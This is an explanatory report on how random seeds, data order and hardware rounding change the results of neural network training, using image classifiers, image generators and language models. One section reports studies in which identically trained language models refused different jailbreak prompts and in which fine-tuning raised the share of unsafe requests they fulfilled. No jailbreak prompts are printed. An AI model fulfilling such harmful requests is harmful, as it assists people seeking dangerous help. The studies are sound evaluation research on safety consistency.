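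The learning rate also affects how sensitive training is to small changes in the starting weights. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) uses a toy model to show that gradient descent becomes chaotic when the steps are large enough. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) maps the final loss of a small image classifier against its starting weights and finds a fractal pattern, in which nearby starting points can lead to quite different losses. Using small steps to avoid this would make training slow. In the experiments in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), the learning rate that gave the fastest training was also one at which nearly every starting point was sensitive to small changes.

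However, training may not be chaotic in the textbook sense, where small differences grow exponentially, as they do in the repeated calculation of Ladkin and colleagues. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between their copies nor the barrier grew exponentially during training.

Findings also differ somewhat on how much the early period matters. When Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let the random choices differ, the final spread in accuracy fell only a little. Their networks kept receiving different random choices for the remaining 450 epochs, while Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else the same. The two studies also measured different things. Networks in the same valley can still give different answers on some pictures, so the spread in accuracy may persist after the barriers have disappeared.

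### Changing one bit

Summers and Dinneen compared the sources of variation by changing each one while holding the others fixed. They trained 100 networks for each source and recorded the spread in accuracy on test images and how often two networks from the same group gave different answers.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Pictures on which two networks disagreed |
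|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The standard deviation with all four sources was 0.26, hardly more than any one of them produced alone. If the four had contributed independently, it would have been about 0.47.

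The last row shows why. The researchers changed the last binary digit of one weight in the first layer, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the original network had an accuracy of 30.85% after three epochs and the altered one had 41.27%. By the end they had reached 90.0% and 90.12%. Yet networks altered in this way disagreed with one another on about one picture in ten, nearly as often as networks with completely different starting weights. Any change to the weights, whatever its source, will set off the same instability.

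A language model and a larger image dataset gave similar results. The effect was weaker on MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits. Networks with a one-bit change disagreed on 0.30% of the test digits, and fully random networks disagreed on 0.56%.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with separate seeds for initialisation, data order and augmentation. After 64 epochs, varying only the initialisation gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 percentage points, and varying all three gave 0.160. With 4,000 runs in each group, the difference was not statistically significant.

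After one epoch of training, by contrast, varying a single source produced only 60% to 75% of the variance from varying all three. The sources still overlapped, since the three shares add up to about twice the total.

Jordan also multiplied one starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test pictures, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. After shorter training, the altered network disagreed with the original on 7.0% to 7.5% of pictures, compared with about 8.5% for networks with different seeds. Changing only the first batch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect. Jordan concluded that almost all the variation comes from training's sensitivity to small changes, not from any particular random choice. The short runs suggest that this sensitivity takes time to have its full effect.

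### Initialisation or data order

Jordan summarises three earlier studies that disagree about whether initialisation or data order matters more. Fort and colleagues found in 2019 that data order had the smaller effect when the learning rate was lower than ideal. In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that fixing the initialisation made networks agree more often but fixing the data order did not. Bouthillier and colleagues reported the same year that data order had the larger effect.

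Recent results are also inconsistent. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that initialisation and data order were equally influential on inputs unlike the training data, but found no effect from either on familiar inputs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined which kinds of text contributed most to a language model's training, and suggests that data order may cause somewhat more variation than initialisation.

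*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that initialisation and data order had almost equal effects on the loss of a language model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only initialisation varied, 0.0072 when only data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five runs, and a standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third. This error may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

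The studies also differ in learning rate, length of training and what they measure. But even a perfect experiment might not settle the question, because the question assumes that each source has a separate share of the variation. For example, a network might have two possible initialisations, A and B, and two possible data orders, 1 and 2, and misread a certain picture only in the combinations A1 and B2. If an experimenter fixes either the initialisation or the order and varies the other, the result changes every time, so whichever is varied seems to explain all the variation. Yet averaged over both orders, A and B each fail half the time, so the choice of initialisation seems to explain none of it.

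The general formula for a result Y is

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | initialisation]) + E[Var(Y | initialisation)]

The first term is the variation between the average results of different initialisations. The second is the variation that remains when the initialisation is fixed, averaged over initialisations. In the example, the first term is zero. The second term includes both the effect of data order and the interaction between order and initialisation, which can't be attributed to either alone. When this interaction is large, there is no clear answer to which source matters more.

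Removing random choices can increase the spread. Raste and colleagues compared ordinary networks with versions that had no shuffling or dropout, so that only the starting weights were random. The middle half of the results covered a wider range without shuffling and dropout on all four datasets, and the range was 2.4 times as wide for predicting California house prices. Shuffling and dropout also usually made the networks more accurate, which may be why their results were more consistent.

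### The FID Lottery

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) made similar measurements for networks that generate images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) scores 50,000 generated images by comparing them with real ones, using features extracted by another network, and a lower score is better. Training these image generators involves a further source of randomness, because fresh noise is added to the pictures at every update and the network learns how to turn noise into an image.

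The researchers trained about 25 networks for each row of the table below and generated ten sets of images with each network. The standard deviation is the spread between the networks' average scores. The last column shows the squared shares, because variances, unlike standard deviations, add when sources are independent.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of the full standard deviation | Share of the full variance |
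|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, initialisation and data order | 0.438 | 100% | 100% |
| Training noise | 0.336 | 77% | 59% |
| Initialisation | 0.294 | 67% | 45% |
| Data order | 0.221 | 51% | 25% |
| Hardware rounding only | 0.047 | 11% | 1% |

The variance shares of the three random choices add up to about 129%, which Dufour and colleagues take as evidence that the sources overlap. The total is weak evidence on its own, because a standard deviation estimated from 25 runs is typically off by about 14%, and errors of that size could account for the excess over 100%. Such errors could also reverse the ranking of training noise and initialisation by size.

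A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers combined each of ten initialisations with each of 15 pairings of data order and training noise. If each initialisation simply raised or lowered the result by a fixed amount, the same one would nearly always come first, but the one with the best average came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings. Most of the ten ranked in the top three with some pairings and in the bottom three with others. Some initialisations were better on average, but much of the effect depended on the combination.

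The last row of the table conflicts with the idea that any small disturbance produces the full variation, at least for these image generators. With every seed fixed, rounding still moved the final weights apart by about 5% to 6% of their overall size, but the networks' scores barely differed. In the classifiers of Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, hardware rounding mattered about as much as initialisation. The generators' scores may have stayed close partly because FID describes a whole set of images, so two networks can produce different images and still get the same score. That cannot be the full explanation, since changing the initialisation did change the score.

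Larger networks and longer training did not remove the variation. Across four sizes of network, the standard deviation stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the average score. In the largest network, the worst seed took two million updates to reach the score that the best seed reached after one million. Dufour and colleagues tested one family of image generators on one dataset, and they caution that other kinds of network may vary more or less.

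### After the last update

A trained network can still use random numbers. An image generator starts each picture from random noise, so its FID varies from one set of images to the next. The standard deviation of FID was 0.137 between sets from the same network and 0.438 between networks. Averaging over more sets reduces the variation from noise but not the variation between networks, just as tossing a coin of unknown bias more times leaves Var(p) unchanged.

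The random choices in training happen only once. When training ends, the developer saves the weights in a file, and every copy of that file contains the same numbers. Using the network does not change its weights, though further training would.

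## What changes and what stays the same between training runs

Two networks that differ only in their random seeds can disagree on one picture in ten and still have almost the same accuracy. Before training a network, a developer can therefore often predict how many answers it will get wrong, but not which ones.

### Sixty thousand runs

In 2023, Jordan measured this by training a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, changing only the seed between runs of the same length. One of the lengths was zero epochs, which leaves the network with its random starting weights, so on average it does no better than guessing.

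| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (percentage points) | Gap between best and worst run (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, but the best seeds gave more than 95%, which means over 10% fewer errors than average. A developer who sees this spread might train many networks and keep the best one. That helps only if that network is really better, and didn't just score higher by chance on these 10,000 test pictures.

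To test whether some networks were really better than others, Jordan split the test pictures into two halves of 5,000. A better network should do well on both. After short training, networks that did well on one half usually did well on the other. After 64 epochs, this correlation had almost disappeared. The top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

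The test pictures are a sample from a much larger population of similar pictures, which statisticians call the distribution. Someone with new pictures to classify cares about accuracy on the whole distribution. Jordan estimated that after 64 epochs this accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points between runs, compared with 0.149 on the test set. Picking the seed with the best test score would therefore gain almost nothing on new pictures.

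### Two test pictures

Results on a single picture can vary much more between training runs than average accuracy does. Of the 60,000 networks that Jordan trained for 64 epochs, 36.2% correctly classified picture 776 in the test set and 60.7% correctly classified picture 796. Before training a network, a developer can only give a probability that it will classify each picture correctly, although the trained network will give the same answer every time.

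If success on picture 796 were independent of success on picture 776, 36.2% × 60.7%, or 21.97%, of the networks would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. So knowing that a network got picture 796 right would not help predict whether it got 776 right. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of pictures in the test set, only five departed from independence by more than 2%.

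If some runs produced generally better networks, errors on different pictures would tend to occur together, because a better network would be more likely to get both right. This happened in the short runs, whose networks had real differences in quality. After 64 epochs the networks are almost equally good, so this common cause has nearly disappeared. In the two-level model, p is a network's accuracy on the whole distribution, and Var(p) is close to zero.

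This independence applies to one network's errors on different pictures. Two networks given the same picture still tend to fail together, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Independence also explains where the estimate of 0.033 comes from. Let εᵢ be the fraction of networks that get picture i wrong. If the errors are independent, the variance of accuracy on n test pictures is

(1/n²) × sum of εᵢ(1−εᵢ) over all n pictures

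A picture that every network gets right adds nothing to the sum, while picture 776, with an ε of 0.638, adds 0.23. For the 64-epoch networks, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the observed value was 0.149. Jordan showed that the excess variance, after a tiny adjustment, estimates how much the networks really differ in quality. Here the excess is 0.149² − 0.145², or about 0.0012, and its square root is 0.034 percentage points, or 0.033 with unrounded inputs.

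After four epochs, the same formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, but the observed value was 0.56. Most of that spread therefore reflects real differences between the networks. The estimated standard deviation on the whole distribution is 0.52 percentage points, so it would be worth training several networks for four epochs and keeping the best.

### Predicting the spread without repeating the training

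Measuring the spread this way takes many training runs. For problems with two classes, Jordan derived a formula that needs only the average error rate and the number of test examples n:

variance of test accuracy ≈ error rate / 2n

With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test pictures, the variance is 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025, so the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points. With 1,000 test pictures, the standard deviation would be 0.5 percentage points, so two equally good networks could easily score a percentage point apart.

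The formula requires the networks to be calibrated as a group. This means that among all the pictures that 30% of the networks call "cat", 30% are cats, and the same holds for every other percentage and class.

To see why this matters, take the pictures that a fraction q of networks call "cat" and the rest call "dog". If such a picture shows a cat, a fraction 1−q of the networks are wrong, and if it shows a dog, a fraction q are wrong. Calibration makes it a cat with probability q, so the average error rate on these pictures is

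q(1−q) + (1−q)q = 2q(1−q)

The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is q(1−q) whichever animal the picture shows, and this is exactly half the error rate. Averaging over all the pictures keeps this ratio, and dividing the average variance by n gives the variance of the test accuracy. The full formula has another term for real differences in quality between networks, but for this classifier it is small enough to ignore.

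Jordan tested the formula on all 511 ways to divide the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. Its predictions accounted for 99.6% of the differences in spread between these tasks. A more common formula, error rate × (1 − error rate)/n, treats every picture as equally hard. For a 5% error rate and 10,000 pictures, it gives a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points instead of 0.16. The mean squared error of its predicted variances for the 511 tasks was 70 times as large.

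With more than two classes, calibration gives only a lower bound on the variance, equal to the error rate divided by the product of n and the number of classes. For the ten-class problem, this bound gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points, half the observed value, so it is a much less useful guide.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

The probability that two networks disagree about a picture, where one labels it "cat" and the other "dog", is also 2q(1−q). If the networks are calibrated, they should therefore disagree about as often as each is wrong.

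This is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on 5% of pictures could disagree on anywhere from 0%, if they make identical mistakes, to 10%, if they never fail on the same picture. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that the disagreement rate is close to the error rate when the two networks learn from separate sets of data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) that the same is true when both networks learn from the same data and differ only in their starting weights or data order.

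Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on three standard datasets. For pairs that shared their training data, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. This held even when the networks trained on only 2,000 pictures and misclassified more than half of the test pictures. Summers and Dinneen's networks also fit the pattern, since they disagreed on just over 10% of pictures and misclassified about 10%.

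Measuring a network's accuracy normally requires someone to label the test pictures by hand. The finding suggests that a developer could instead estimate it by training a second network from another seed, running both on unlabelled pictures and counting the disagreements.

Jiang and colleagues proved that calibration makes the disagreement rate and the error rate equal on average, but not that training will produce calibrated networks. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), Kirsch and Gal object that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error rate would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The objection matters most for unfamiliar data. The approximation has worked well on data like the training set, for which developers usually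 have some labels anyway.

### Where the regularity breaks

Jordan found two situations in which some networks really were better than others. One involved BERT, a language model from 2018 that comes in two sizes. Developers usually fine-tune it, or train it a little further on examples of a particular task. Jordan fine-tuned each size 1,000 times to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning.

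For the smaller model, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of accuracy on the whole distribution was only 0.21 points. For BERT-large the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation reflected real differences in how well the networks performed. Its best and worst runs differed by more than 15 points. Earlier researchers had improved their results by fine-tuning repeatedly and keeping the best network. That is sensible with BERT-large, but with the smaller model it mostly selects networks that happened to do well on the particular examples used to compare them.

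Newer work also reports large differences between fine-tuning runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks and found variances in accuracy as high as 18.22 on one task and 12.83 on another, or standard deviations of about 4.3 and 3.6 percentage points. It did not separate real differences from the effect of small test sets. It also checked a popular belief that 42 is an especially good seed, and found no sign that any of the five was best across tasks.

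The other exception was test data unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and estimated how much their accuracy really varied on several kinds of picture. On ImageNet photographs the standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points, almost the same as for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object, it was 0.257 points. In a typical group of 50 networks, the best and worst on the drawings would differ by more than a percentage point, although their accuracy on photographs would be almost the same.

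The training data constrains how networks classify photographs much more than how they classify drawings, so the random choices of training may matter more for drawings. That is only a guess, and Jordan calls the reason unknown. Jiang and colleagues also had mixed results with unfamiliar data. They used photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, training on one style and testing on another. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement still roughly matched the error rate, except in three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches.

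Training settings also affect how much networks differ between runs. When Jordan raised the classifier's learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but the estimated variance on the whole distribution rose fivefold. A small increase in the spread of test accuracy can therefore accompany a large increase in real differences between networks.

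### Language models trained from several seeds

Image classifiers of this kind are small and take little compute to train, which made it practical to train 60,000 of them. Researchers have far fewer repeated training runs of language models, and most of those models are also small by current standards.

For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added 45 training runs to Pythia, an existing family of language models. This gave ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The random seeds changed both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across runs of the same size, but the individual answers were not.

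The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ settled at about 0.5. If two networks each choose among four options equally often, they agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

In two of the ten runs at the largest size, the loss suddenly jumped during training and accuracy fell well below that of the other eight. The weight statistics of these two runs departed from the usual pattern long before their scores dropped. However, the researchers needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, which is too late to save much computing.

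Accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks highest. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel compared the probabilities that Pythia models trained with different seeds gave to every possible next word or piece of a word. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, they grew sharply apart while learning to use context, even though every model was still improving. They then slowly became more alike again. The larger models did this faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

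Models trained from different seeds agreed most in their predictions of common words and grammatical words such as "the". They differed more on rare words than they had before training, when they all gave every word nearly the same probability. We can therefore predict an unseen run's routine text more reliably than the unusual words that often carry the information.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) report the largest set of repeated runs in this literature in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten language models with 7 billion weights each on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. The table gives results for four of their tests at the end of training.

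| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 |

The spread is largest on the tests with the fewest questions, as it would be if the models were about equally good and differed mainly in which questions they got wrong. Jordan's formula can be tried on PIQA, which has two options per question. It predicts a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points, twice the observed value. With ten runs, chance is probably not the explanation for the gap. The calibration condition probably fails here, because these models seem to repeat one another's mistakes more often than the formula allows. If so, counting disagreements between two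 of them would underestimate their error rate.

### Abilities that appear in only some runs

The average score over many runs can be misleading when each network either learns a skill or doesn't. If half the networks scored 90% on a task and the rest scored zero, the average would be 45%, a score no network got.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports such splits among small networks trained from hundreds of seeds. In one task, networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40 digits. At many network sizes the results formed two clusters, one of networks that could handle the longer numbers and one of networks that mostly failed.

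The researchers found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion weights. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights and continued the training 80 times. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the new training data, some of the 80 networks learned to answer in the required format, and others scored almost nothing. With more than 20%, all 80 learned the format. A version with 1.5 billion weights learned the format reliably from the 10% mix.

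Such clusters can be an artifact of a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the probability the network assigns to the right answer, and the two clusters remained.

These results may explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Researchers usually train one network at each size. If the chance of learning a skill rises gradually with size, a single series of networks can still jump from failure to success, and another series with different seeds may jump at a different size.

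Even when every run learns a skill, the timing can vary. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined when each Pythia model learned to continue a repeated sequence. At the smaller sizes, some of the ten runs never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs did, but at different points in training. Larger models learned the skill earlier on average.

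The change was abrupt and coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier words the network uses for its next prediction. The researchers took a copy of the network from just before the change and gave it the attention patterns from just after. The copy gained most of the missing ability, so the patterns were probably what the earlier network lacked. The researchers mostly tested each skill on a single example, which makes the timing precise but gives less evidence of how widely the network can apply the skill.

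An ability of this kind is like the coin with two heads or two tails. A few tests of the finished network will usually show whether it has the ability. Tests of a network trained with another seed may not show whether the first one has it, unless the model is large enough for nearly every run to succeed.

### Refusing harmful requests

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then post-train it to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Safety researchers usually test a single finished model, so their results may depend on the random seed used in either stage.

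Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models of about 1 billion weights each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, with different seeds. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. Jailbreaks are harmful requests in a form meant to get past a model's safety training. An automatic judge recorded whether the model refused.

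For every pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two models' refusal rates across prompts, where 1 would be a perfect match. They corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
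| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining with the same data had nearly as much effect on which prompts a model refused as repeating it with different data. The 0.811 is also less impressive than it looks, because almost any two of these models will refuse the most obviously harmful requests.

Reusing the seed did little to reproduce a model's refusals. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed on their own hardware. Models from different runs in this set of three had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same data and 0.985 for models that shared a run. The two repeats did not match each other much better, although both used the same hardware and software. Small rounding differences during training were apparently enough to change which requests the finished model refused. A developer who wants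 the same refusals again has to keep the weights, not just the seed.

The overall refusal rate varied as well. A single model's rate typically differed from the average for its pretraining data by 3.44 percentage points, almost as much as the standard deviation of the averages across the 25 datasets, which was 3.5 points. When the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time.

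The overall rate varied more here than in Jordan's image classifiers, where it was almost constant. If the seed decided the outcome for each prompt independently, the rate over 3,212 prompts would have a standard deviation of at most 0.9 percentage points. The actual variation was much larger, so some models must have been more likely to refuse across many prompts at once. Jailbreaks are meant to differ from the examples in safety training, so this may be another case of unfamiliar test data.

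The automatic judge is a weakness of the study because it missed many refusals. Correcting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate from 53% to about 28%. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, and again found that models from the same pretraining run matched more closely.

The seed used in a later stage of training, such as fine-tuning, can matter too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two language models on harmless general-purpose questions, with five seeds for each combination of model and data. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each network fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share in every case, so the direction of the effect did not depend on the seed.

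The size of the effect was less stable. In the most extreme case, a model with 1 billion weights fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed. If the results varied only through independent variation from request to request, five runs would typically differ by no more than about 5 points, so the 9-point gap suggests a real difference. But this was the largest gap among many comparisons, and random choices in generating the answers may have widened it.

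Many safety studies repeat training fewer times than this. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three ways of training Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The two seeds differed by up to 2.3 percentage points in how often the model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request, and by up to 8 points in how often it refused a harmless one. The effects of the training data were much larger than these gaps, so that comparison seems reliable. Two runs are still far too few to measure the spread. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from two runs extends from about half the estimate to 32 times it. With ten runs, it extends from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

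### The shortage of large repeated runs

Van der Wal and colleagues list only a few other sets of language models that differ by seed. One contains 25 versions of the smaller BERT model, and another contains ten versions of GPT-2, split between two sizes, both below 400 million weights. Madaan and colleagues' ten models, with 7 billion weights each, are by far the largest, but their checkpoints from partway through training are not public.

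The main obstacle to repeating training runs is the amount of computing they require. According to Chang and colleagues, each of those ten runs took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a graphics processor for AI work. All ten would take a single A100 about 17 years. The models that leading companies sell take far more computing to train, and none of these studies repeats a run at that scale.

Results from smaller models do not clearly show what would happen in much larger ones. Larger Pythia models learned skills more reliably and became more alike late in training, which suggests that the seed may matter less as models grow. But the two outlier runs were at the largest size that van der Wal and colleagues trained. In the refusal experiments, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The differences between these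 figures are too small, and the range of sizes too narrow, to support a forecast for models hundreds of times larger.

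## Whether variation between training runs is chance or ignorance

Of the 60,000 networks that Jordan trained from different seeds, 36.2% classified picture 776 correctly. A developer about to train one more can reasonably give it a 36.2% chance of getting that picture right. Researchers who would accept that figure still disagree about whether the uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic.

### Two labels for the same variation

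The aleatory label seems natural because developers usually pick the seed arbitrarily, as if by rolling a die. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) suggests thinking of training as drawing a random sample from a space of functions from inputs to outputs. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) write in *Position* that variation from initial weights and data order is present even with infinite data. For example, the one-weight loss (w²−1)² has equally good minima at 1 and −1. If extra data leaves the shape of the loss unchanged, the starting weight still determines which minimum training reaches.

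Variation between training runs can be called epistemic because the developer can record the seed. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) treat the trained weights as a function of the data and the seed, so the same data and seed always give the same weights, and anyone can find out what they are by running the training. Jain and Bates also call the fitted network random "even with the training data fixed". This is compatible with the first statement because the weights still vary when someone draws the seed at random.

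Whether the variation counts as chance or ignorance therefore depends on how one describes the process. Even a full description of the data and the algorithm doesn't determine the result if it says only that a seed is drawn at random. If it also specifies the seed, the result is determined, at least on hardware that repeats its calculations exactly.

Machine-learning researchers often call variation between training runs epistemic. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) listed random initialisation as a source of epistemic uncertainty, and Jain and Bates, and Jiménez and colleagues, use the same label. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) argue in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that the variation is epistemic because better optimisation, a more stable training objective or an ensemble would reduce it. Jiménez and colleagues also count changing the learning algorithm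 as a way to reduce epistemic uncertainty, so the variation can be epistemic even if it would persist with infinite data. Anyone who defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data would remove cannot call such persistent variation epistemic. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) uses a formal proof to argue against that definition.

The reason Haußmann and colleagues give is weak if "epistemic" refers to knowledge. A casino could load a die so that it always landed on six. That would end the uncertainty about future rolls, but nobody would have learned anything about the fair die. A developer who switches to a more stable training method has also replaced one process with another. Averaging ten networks gives steadier answers, just as the average of ten rolls is steadier than one roll, but each roll is as random as before.

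### Before and after training

A better argument for the epistemic label applies only once the network exists. Before training, the developer is asking about a distribution over the networks a run could produce, and the 36.2% describes that distribution. The developer may not know the figure exactly, and that part of the uncertainty is epistemic. Ten runs would estimate it with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and 60,000 runs would reduce the error to 0.2. But even a perfect estimate would not tell the developer whether the next network will get the picture right.

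After training, the question is what this particular network will do, and it will get picture 776 right either every time or never. Someone who has not tested it should still put the chance that it is right at 36.2%, as with a coin that has landed but is still covered. Showing the network the picture once would now settle the matter, while training another 60,000 networks would not change the forecast.

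| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What will a run produce? | What will this network do? |
| Subject | A distribution over networks | One fixed set of weights |
| What is random | The seed and any hardware rounding | The inputs, and any random numbers used to produce an answer |
| What is unknown | The shape of the distribution | The network's behaviour on untried inputs |
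| Most useful evidence | More training runs | Tests of this network |

*No Safe Dose* (2026) shows how much of the uncertainty can change from chance to ignorance. The researchers trained image generators on data with no unsafe pictures, using five training seeds. They then ran each of the five networks with five seeds for the generation noise and measured the share of unsafe images each time. The 25 results had a standard deviation of 2.68 percentage points, and the training seed accounted for 55% of the variance. Before training, a developer would count that 55% as chance. After training, the seed's effect is a fixed property of the network that tests can reveal, although the generation noise is still new for every image.

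The researchers repeated this with training data in which 1.21% of the pictures were unsafe. The standard deviation was only 0.65 points, and the training seed accounted for 6% of the variance, so testing one of these networks would be a good guide to the others. The percentages are rough because each group had only five networks, and the 55% came mainly from two seeds with unusually low rates.

The same change happens with ordinary programs. Before the team writes a program, the customer who ordered it faces a distribution over the programs the team might write. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 6 of the 27 versions never failed on a million inputs, so a customer who ordered one more version from similar programmers could give it about a 22% chance of doing as well. Once the customer has the program, its text determines which inputs will fail, and the customer learns more by testing it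 than by ordering others.

Engineers call the uncertainty about a shipped program's faults epistemic, even though programmers have no seed that anyone could record and run again. The label therefore doesn't depend on a recorded seed for a finished network either, since the network's weights are fixed whether or not the seed was kept.

It is harder to say when chance turns into ignorance. If the hardware repeats its calculations exactly, the choice of seed already determines the network, although nobody can work out the result without running the training. Ladkin and colleagues' chaotic program had the same property. On ordinary graphics processors, how much the seeds determine depends on the network. Fixing every seed removed about 99% of the variance in the scores of the image generators that Dufour and colleagues trained, so the scores were nearly settled once the seeds were chosen. Reusing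 a seed did little to determine the refusals of Chang and colleagues' language models, so most of the outcome was still open when pretraining began and settled by the time it ended.

The before-training question can arise again after a product is in use. According to *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, developers often retrain their models as new data arrives. If a customer tests a service in January and the developer retrains the network in February, the January tests are evidence about the new network only to the extent that training runs produce similar networks.

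Developers may also train several networks and release the best one. The same paper reports that Dodge and colleagues beat published validation results for BERT by 7% after trying different seeds. A forecast for a network chosen this way should use the distribution of best results from several runs, not of results from single runs.

*Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for particle physicists, recommends treating a trained network as a fixed function and keeping the variability of training separate. For example, if a network picks out electrons from the signals in a detector, physicists can use calibration data or simulations to measure how often it accepts an electron, without knowing what another seed would have produced. This approach suits an experiment that uses one network throughout, but it doesn't suit a researcher who claims that a training method is reliable,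 since that claim also covers networks that nobody has trained yet.

### The determinist view

All of this treats a random seed as real chance, at least until someone draws it. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, takes the strict determinist's position that there was never any chance involved. "Skill issue" is internet slang for a failure that is the player's own fault. The post's author presented it as a half-joke with a serious point and disclosed that a language model had written the text from the author's ideas. A moderator later unlisted the post for that reason, but left it and its comments available through a link.

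The post points out that classical physics treats the standard examples of aleatory uncertainty, such as coin flips, dice, turbulence and thermal noise in sensors, as deterministic. Laplace's demon could predict them all, and people call them random only because their measurements are too coarse or their computers too slow to do the same.

Quantum mechanics is the one possible exception in the post, and whether it is an exception depends on the interpretation. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the results of measurements are truly random. In the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs, and observers are uncertain only about which branch of the universe they are in. In Bohmian mechanics, the results follow from the particles' starting positions, which nobody knows.

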